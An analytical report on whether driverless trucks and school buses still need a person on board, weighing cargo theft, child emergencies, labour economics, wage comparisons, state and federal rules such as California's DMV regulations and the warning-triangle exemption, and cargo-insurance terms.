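Sandia's course relies on people to protect the most valuable loads. Crews and escorts watch the nuclear transporter throughout the trip and fight off attackers, while its vault gives them time to do so. Sandia considers it "nearly impossible" for technology alone to hold off a well-planned attack until help arrives from far away. A stronger vault may reduce the number of escorts, but the plan still has to work without the local police, who may be too far away.

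Most freight thieves are less determined than people who want nuclear material. A remote worker may be able to scare off someone pilfering from trailers at a truck stop with a light and a voice. An organised gang after a million dollars' worth of processors is more like Sandia's attackers, and will keep working if it knows that nobody can arrive for 15 minutes. Carriers can therefore replace guards with cameras, locks and a control room for many ordinary loads, but the same equipment may not protect the loads that now travel under escort.

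Machines can detect most of what a guard would notice, a person at a desk can judge alarms and answer to the customer, and steel doors can slow thieves down. But someone still has to come and stop the thieves, and a company that removes its guards usually relies on police or a hired patrol for this. Sharing responders among many trucks works well in a guarded yard, where one team may be two minutes from every trailer. On an empty highway, the nearest officer may be half an hour away and busy with a crash.

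Unlike a trailer in a car park, an automated truck can drive towards help if it detects a problem while it can still move. If the truck and a patrol car are 30 miles apart and drive towards each other at 60 mph, they will meet in 15 minutes, half the time the officer would need to reach a parked truck. Carriers could arrange safe places in advance, such as a staffed depot or a weigh station, so that the truck does not pull onto the shoulder when something goes wrong.

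Passengers have much less time in some emergencies, and a lock cannot delay the harm. A child choking on a school bus may suffer brain damage after about four minutes without oxygen. Emergency responders in the Resuscitation study typically took longer than that, and even if a drone arrived first, it could not get inside the bus to help.

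## Jobs, pay, law and the cost of keeping a person on board

School districts and freight carriers will mostly decide who, if anyone, rides along by weighing that person's wage against the harm they prevent. A child choking on a school bus, for example, needs someone close enough to help, but that person must be paid for every trip, and such emergencies are rare. The wage may change once a machine does the driving, and some places legally require a person on board regardless of cost.

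### Who gets the tasks that are left

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine takes over some of the tasks, and what happens to the worker depends on those that remain. Agrawal and colleagues (2019) show how prediction, which fills in missing information, combines with judgement in such tasks.

Their example is a doctor who has to decide how likely a disease must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. The answer depends on the cost of a needless biopsy and the cost of a missed disease. An adult on a school bus faces the same kind of choice. Stopping to call an ambulance makes sense if

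p × H > S

where p is the chance that the child is seriously ill, H is the harm of driving on, and S is the cost of stopping. Software may come to estimate p better than an attendant can. People still have to set H and S, although a school board could do this in advance for common cases.

A machine can take over the whole decision only if people can specify what it should do for every prediction it makes. They can do this for braking, and automating it is also more valuable because machines react faster. They would struggle to do it for a quarrel between children on a school bus, because the right response depends on who the children are and what has happened between them before.

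Agrawal and colleagues decline to forecast whether cheaper prediction will create or destroy jobs overall, but they expect trouble for workers whose core skill is prediction. They give London's taxi drivers as an example. The drivers spent two to four years memorising the city's streets and the shortest routes between them. Their knowledge stopped being scarce when navigation apps gave it to anyone with a phone.

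A bus driver's core skill is driving, so a district may prefer someone else for the work that remains once buses drive themselves. A long list of non-driving tasks therefore shows that work will remain, but not that drivers will keep it.

### Truck drivers' other work

Gittleman and Monaco (2020), two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that predictions of millions of lost jobs were overstated. They argued that people had miscounted the drivers, that drivers do more than drive, and that some kinds of trucking are much harder to automate than others.

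The often-quoted figure of 3 million drivers is much too high because it includes delivery van drivers and sales workers with a route, according to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*. Only 1.7 million people drove tractor-trailers in 2016. Monaco told Fleet Owner that 300,000 to 400,000 of them, about a fifth, were long-haul drivers, the group most exposed to automation. The sociologist Steve Viscelli reached a similar figure of 294,000 long-distance drivers with few specialised tasks, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*.

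A University of Michigan study produced a wider range by looking at where and when automated trucks could run. SupplyChainBrain reports that the trucks could replace 10 percent of human driving if they worked only in the Sun Belt, and could take half of the country's trucking hours if they ran nationwide in the warmer months. Half of the hours is hard to reconcile with a fifth of the drivers, so the study presumably counted only long-haul hours.

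Drivers also inspect loads, secure cargo, check their vehicles and keep logs. More than 80 percent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy physical strength, mostly for loading and unloading. Gittleman and Monaco found no widespread testing of machines that could do this work, and they asked who would protect the cargo when a driverless truck broke down.

Driverless freight in 2026 supports some of these predictions. The effect on jobs is still tiny. If Aurora's planned 200 trucks each cover 200,000 miles a year, they will do the work of about 400 drivers, or roughly one in every 800 to 1,000 long-haul drivers. The forecast that long-haul jobs would go first has been less accurate. Aurora started with long highway routes, but Gatik runs short trips and Kodiak's first driverless trucks worked in oilfields. *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking,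 2026) reports that in late September Kodiak still had an observer on board between Dallas and Houston, whom it planned to remove by the end of the year. A short trip can be easy to automate if the truck repeats it every day, so some local jobs that looked safe in 2020 are also at risk.

The non-driving tasks remain, as Gittleman and Monaco expected, but other people now do many of them. Warehouse staff load the trailers, and trained inspectors check the trucks before they leave the depot. On some of Aurora's longer routes, a roadside specialist rides in the back. A company can spread an inspector's time over many trucks, which it could not do with a driver.

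Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from a developer of self-driving trucks, makes a more optimistic version of the argument. It predicts that automation will improve the trucking workforce without replacing it, and cites as evidence more than 240,000 driving jobs that will become available each year until 2033. But most openings in a large occupation arise because people retire or leave, so there can be many openings even when the occupation is shrinking.

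### Whether the expert task goes

A job can also survive at lower pay. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that pay depends on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert tasks in a job. Expert tasks need training or knowledge that few people have. If automation removes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify, and pay tends to rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall, but employers may hire more of them.

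Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two office jobs that computers changed over about 40 years. Software took over the filing and simple arithmetic that accounting clerks did, leaving them the difficult reconciliations. The clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their numbers fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the pricing and tracking calculations to scanners and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent, and their numbers grew 175 percent.

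American taxi drivers followed the same pattern as the inventory clerks. The lecture slides *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) show that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 percent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 percent above it in 2018. From 2000 to 2018, their pay fell by 5 percent relative to other workers'. Navigation apps are probably only part of the reason, because ride-hailing companies also made it much easier for part-time drivers to find customers.

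Driving is the expert task on a school bus. American school bus drivers need a commercial licence with passenger and school bus endorsements, while monitors don't. Recent federal surveys put typical pay at roughly $22 an hour for drivers and $17 for monitors. Autor and Thompson's theory therefore predicts that an attendant on a driverless bus would earn about what a monitor earns now, nearly a quarter less than a driver.

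Their measure of expertise also ranks this sort of work near the bottom. It scores tasks by how rare the words in their descriptions are, and guarding street crossings for schoolchildren scores very low. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year, or about $17.50 an hour for full-time work. The measure may be unfair to care work, since a task such as calming a frightened six-year-old can be described in common words even though many adults do it badly. But employers pay for skills that are hard to find, and districts evidently find enough people to do this work for $17 an hour, at least on the buses that now carry a monitor.

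A district could change this by requiring the attendant, as the only adult on board, to be qualified in first aid, safe restraint and evacuation. Fewer people could then apply, and pay would have to rise. Streetsblog USA reported in 2022 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hoped for something similar on city buses. They thought imperfect automation, with a trained operator still in charge, could bring bus operators closer to airline pilots in status and pay if federal regulators acted early. Pilots have kept their pay partly because the law requires airlines to put two licensed pilots in the cockpit, and no such law protects a bus driver whose vehicle can drive itself.

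The small gap in pay between drivers and monitors also weakens the financial case for automating a school bus. Someone who works five hours a day for 180 school days earns about $19,800 as a driver and $15,300 as a monitor, so replacing the driver with a monitor would save a district $4,500 a year per bus. At 85 cents a mile, the starting price of Aurora's subscription, the automated driving system for a bus that covers 12,000 miles a year would cost $10,200, more than twice the saving. A system for residential streets full of children might well cost more than one for highways. A district that intends to keep an adult on board therefore has little reason to automate the driving unless it cannot find drivers or expects the automated system to crash less often.

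Long-haul truck driving is among the worst-paid work in the industry, at around $47,000 for some 300 days a year on the road, and local jobs pay better, according to SupplyChainBrain. Automation could therefore push drivers towards better jobs. Viscelli's report projects that new freight jobs may outnumber the long-distance jobs lost, but Working Partnerships USA, which worked on the report, calls the overall picture "no less concerning". If a few hundred thousand long-haul drivers looked for local work within a few years, they would compete with the drivers already doing it and drive down pay.

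### When a guard pays for himself

The choice to put someone on board comes down to a simple comparison. A person is worth the money if

w < Δp × L

where w is the cost of employing that person for the trip, Δp is how much he or she lowers the probability of a loss, and L is the size of the loss. A guard who costs $400 must cut the chance of losing a $200,000 load by 0.2 percentage points, which means preventing one theft in every 500 trips. For a $10 million load, a cut of 0.004 points is enough, or one theft in every 25,000 trips.

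The $400 is realistic for one unarmed guard on a 1,000-mile trip. American security guards typically earn a little over $18 an hour, and the trip takes about 17 hours. Payroll taxes and benefits bring the total to roughly $400. A second guard to share the shift, a weapon or a flight home would cost extra.

Overhaul's count for 2025 works out to one recorded theft per 78 million miles that tractor-trailers drove, or one per 78,000 trips of 1,000 miles. The table uses both that rate and one 15 times higher, to allow for unrecorded thefts.

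| | $200,000 load | $10 million load |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per trip at the recorded rate | $2.56 | $128 |
| Average loss per trip at 15 times that rate | $38 | $1,923 |
| Theft risk at which a guard who prevents half of all thefts breaks even | 1 in 250 | 1 in 12,500 |

On the $200,000 load, a guard would cost about ten times as much as thieves take on average, even at the higher rate. These figures overstate what a guard could save, because Overhaul's count includes thefts from warehouses, which someone riding in a truck cannot prevent. Putting a guard on every driverless truck would therefore waste money for ordinary freight, and few trucks carry one today.

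The decision is closer for the $10 million load, where a guard who stops half of all thefts breaks even once the risk is about six times the recorded average. Thieves look for valuable loads, so the risk to a trailer of AI processors could easily be that high, but nobody publishes theft rates by the value of the load. A large insurer could calculate them from its own claims.

Carriers also need to compare the guard with cheaper protection. Suppose a $10 million load has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being stolen, an average loss of $2,000 a trip. If locks and monitored cameras halve that risk, a guard who halves it again saves $500, so paying $400 for the guard is still worthwhile. If the equipment removes three-quarters of the risk, the same guard saves only $250, which is less than the $400. Better equipment can therefore eliminate guards' jobs even if it doesn't do everything a guard does.

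### What an attendant costs per child

An attendant's cost per pupil depends mostly on how many children share the vehicle. About three and a half hours of a monitor's time costs $60 a day, or $1.50 per pupil on a bus of forty and $15 in a car of four. Over a school year of 180 days, that comes to $270 per pupil on the bus and $2,700 in the car. American districts typically spend somewhat more than $1,000 a year on each pupil they transport, so most could probably afford an attendant on the bus, but one in the car would cost more per pupil than they now spend on the whole service.

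The break-even rule is harder to apply to children, because someone has to put a price on harm to them. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million when it decides which safety measures are worthwhile. An attendant at $60 a day costs $10,800 a year, so attendants would have to prevent one death for about every 1,300 years of combined service to break even. If every one of the country's 396,800 school bus drivers had an attendant, the attendants would have to prevent about 300 deaths a year, but states reported only 25 deaths in the loading area in five years.

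Deaths alone therefore cannot justify a second adult on every bus that already has a driver. The case for one has to rest on injuries, bullying, missed restraints and the needs of particular pupils. On a driverless bus, the attendant would be the only adult, and nobody knows how many more children would be harmed without one. An increase large enough to reach the break-even point seems unlikely on a bus full of teenagers. It is more plausible on a bus carrying forty five-year-olds, because one fire with no adult on board could kill more children than die around school buses in several years.

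Many parents would presumably pay $1.50 a day for the reassurance of an attendant, regardless of the statistics. But requiring an adult on board also harms families if the district cannot find one and cancels the route. In a survey by the school ride company HopSkipDrive, 11 percent of parents had lost a job because they had to choose between work and driving their child, according to an opinion piece in School Bus Fleet. The figure deserves some caution because the company sells an alternative to the bus.

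### Laws that require a person in the truck

Some laws require a person on board whether or not that person's work justifies the wage. Head Start's rules and some pupils' education plans already require one on school buses. The longest dispute over trucks has been in California, where the legislature twice passed a bill to require a human operator in heavy automated trucks. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and again in 2024.

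Driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds were illegal in California until April 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban. A company must now test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules therefore require a person on board only during the first phase. Each phase would take six months for ten trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year.

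Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test autonomous trucks in California (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

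The Teamsters sued the DMV in August. The union accuses the department of using a shortcut meant for minor changes, with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year, and of claiming that the rules would eliminate no jobs (Teamsters, 2026). The union warns in its complaint that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in the state, according to Missoula Current.

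The two claims are less contradictory than they sound. Few drivers will lose their jobs in the first year, because the automated trucks will still have drivers in them. A long-run loss of zero jobs is not believable, but 200,000 is probably too high, because that figure includes everyone employed to drive a semi-truck in California, even those who make local deliveries. Gittleman and Monaco's estimate for long-haul drivers in the entire country was only 300,000 to 400,000.

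The union also argues on safety grounds, noting that these trucks can weigh 80,000 pounds. It cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the new rules. The industry answers that driverless trucks will save lives and help with a driver shortage, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

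A safety driver is valuable while a company is still finding faults in its software. The benefit shrinks as faults become rarer, partly because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, but the cost stays the same. A truck driver's pay and benefits come to roughly a dollar a mile, so a permanent requirement to keep a driver on board would cost Aurora about $40 million a year on the 40 million miles it plans for its 200 trucks, half the revenue it expects from them. Few carriers would pay for both a machine and a driver, so the requirement would protect drivers' jobs mainly by keeping driverless trucks out of the state.

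Other states have chosen differently. Kentucky's 2024 law required a human in automated vehicles over 62,000 pounds, but only until the end of July 2026. Texas has allowed vehicles with nobody on board since 2017. It has since added safety rules, covered in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (June 2026), but companies there still run trucks with empty driver's seats. If one state on a route required a person and its neighbours did not, a carrier could have someone board at the state line. This would cost less than paying a person for the whole trip, but it would add a stop where thieves could wait.

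Federal rules could end these differences. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation's new strategy on automated vehicles includes plans for driverless truck regulations and freight corridors that cross state lines. The department was still working on them in late October, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

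### The warning triangles

An older federal rule indirectly came close to requiring a person in every truck. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes to put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the furthest stands about 200 feet behind the truck. No automated truck can set out triangles, so a carrier that wanted to follow the rule exactly needed someone on board for a task that takes a few minutes and is rarely needed.

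Aurora and Waymo, which also developed trucks at one time, asked for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that beacons would be at least as safe (FMCSA, 2024). Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency gave it permission, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA advances study on whether warning triangles behind stopped semi trucks*. Temporary permission was still in force in the summer of 2026 under FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), which ran until 9 October.

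A five-year exemption that took effect on 7 October lets certain Level 4 trucks use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles, according to Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. It covers Aurora and any other company with equivalent trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. The beacons must have a backup power supply and start flashing within five minutes, half the time a driver has to set out triangles. Companies must also report certain crashes within five days. The exemption does not cover trucks carrying hazardous materials, so a driverless fuel tanker would still need someone to put out the triangles.

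The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected that Aurora's evidence covered too narrow a range of weather, light and roads. Other groups worried that a hill, a bend or the truck's own trailer could hide the beacons. That concern is reasonable, because at 65 mph a triangle 200 feet behind the truck gives an approaching driver about two seconds' extra warning when a bend hides the truck. On a straight road at night, a flashing beacon is probably visible from much farther away than a triangle. FMCSA also noted that with beacons nobody has to walk along the edge of a highway.

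The agency is still studying whether triangles improve safety at all, so it has been comparing beacons with a device whose benefit it does not know. The association told the agency in January that it should not grant special exemptions to fast-track an unproven technology, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026). But keeping the old rule would have meant paying thousands of people to ride in trucks to set out triangles, which are also unproven.

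### What insurers may ask for

Insurers can also require a person on board by refusing to cover a load without one. Federal law requires carriers of ordinary freight to hold at least $750,000 of insurance for harm to other people, but since 2011 most have not had to insure the cargo itself. Shippers and brokers usually require cargo insurance in their contracts, and $100,000 of cover is common. For a load worth millions, an insurer can set conditions, such as approved parking, a hidden tracker, a second driver or an escort.

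Many cargo policies exclude theft from an unattended vehicle, or cover it only if the vehicle is locked and parked in a guarded yard. A truck with nobody in it is always unattended in the ordinary sense. English judges defined the term in *Starfire Diamond Rings v Angel* (1962), after a thief took jewellery from a car while the man in charge of it was a short walk away. In their view, someone attends a vehicle only if he can see any attempt to interfere with it and has a reasonable prospect of preventing it. A remote worker watching a camera can see an attempt, but has little prospect of preventing it if the police are 15 minutes away.

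A carrier and its insurer can agree on a definition of "attended" that better suits driverless trucks. They might count a parked truck as attended if someone monitors its cameras and a patrol can reach it before thieves could get through the doors. There seems to be no standard wording for this yet. A carrier that switches to driverless trucks without changing its insurance policy could find out after a theft that the loss isn't covered.

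Insurance also changes who has a reason to hire a guard. Suppose a carrier insures a $10 million load but must bear the first $100,000 of any loss. For the carrier to break even, a $400 guard must cut the risk of theft by 0.4 percentage points, 100 times as much as without insurance. The carrier will not hire a guard who cuts the risk by less, even when the guard would save far more than $400 in expected losses, because most of the saving would go to the insurer. The insurer can correct this by requiring a guard or by taking at least $400 off the premium for each guarded trip.
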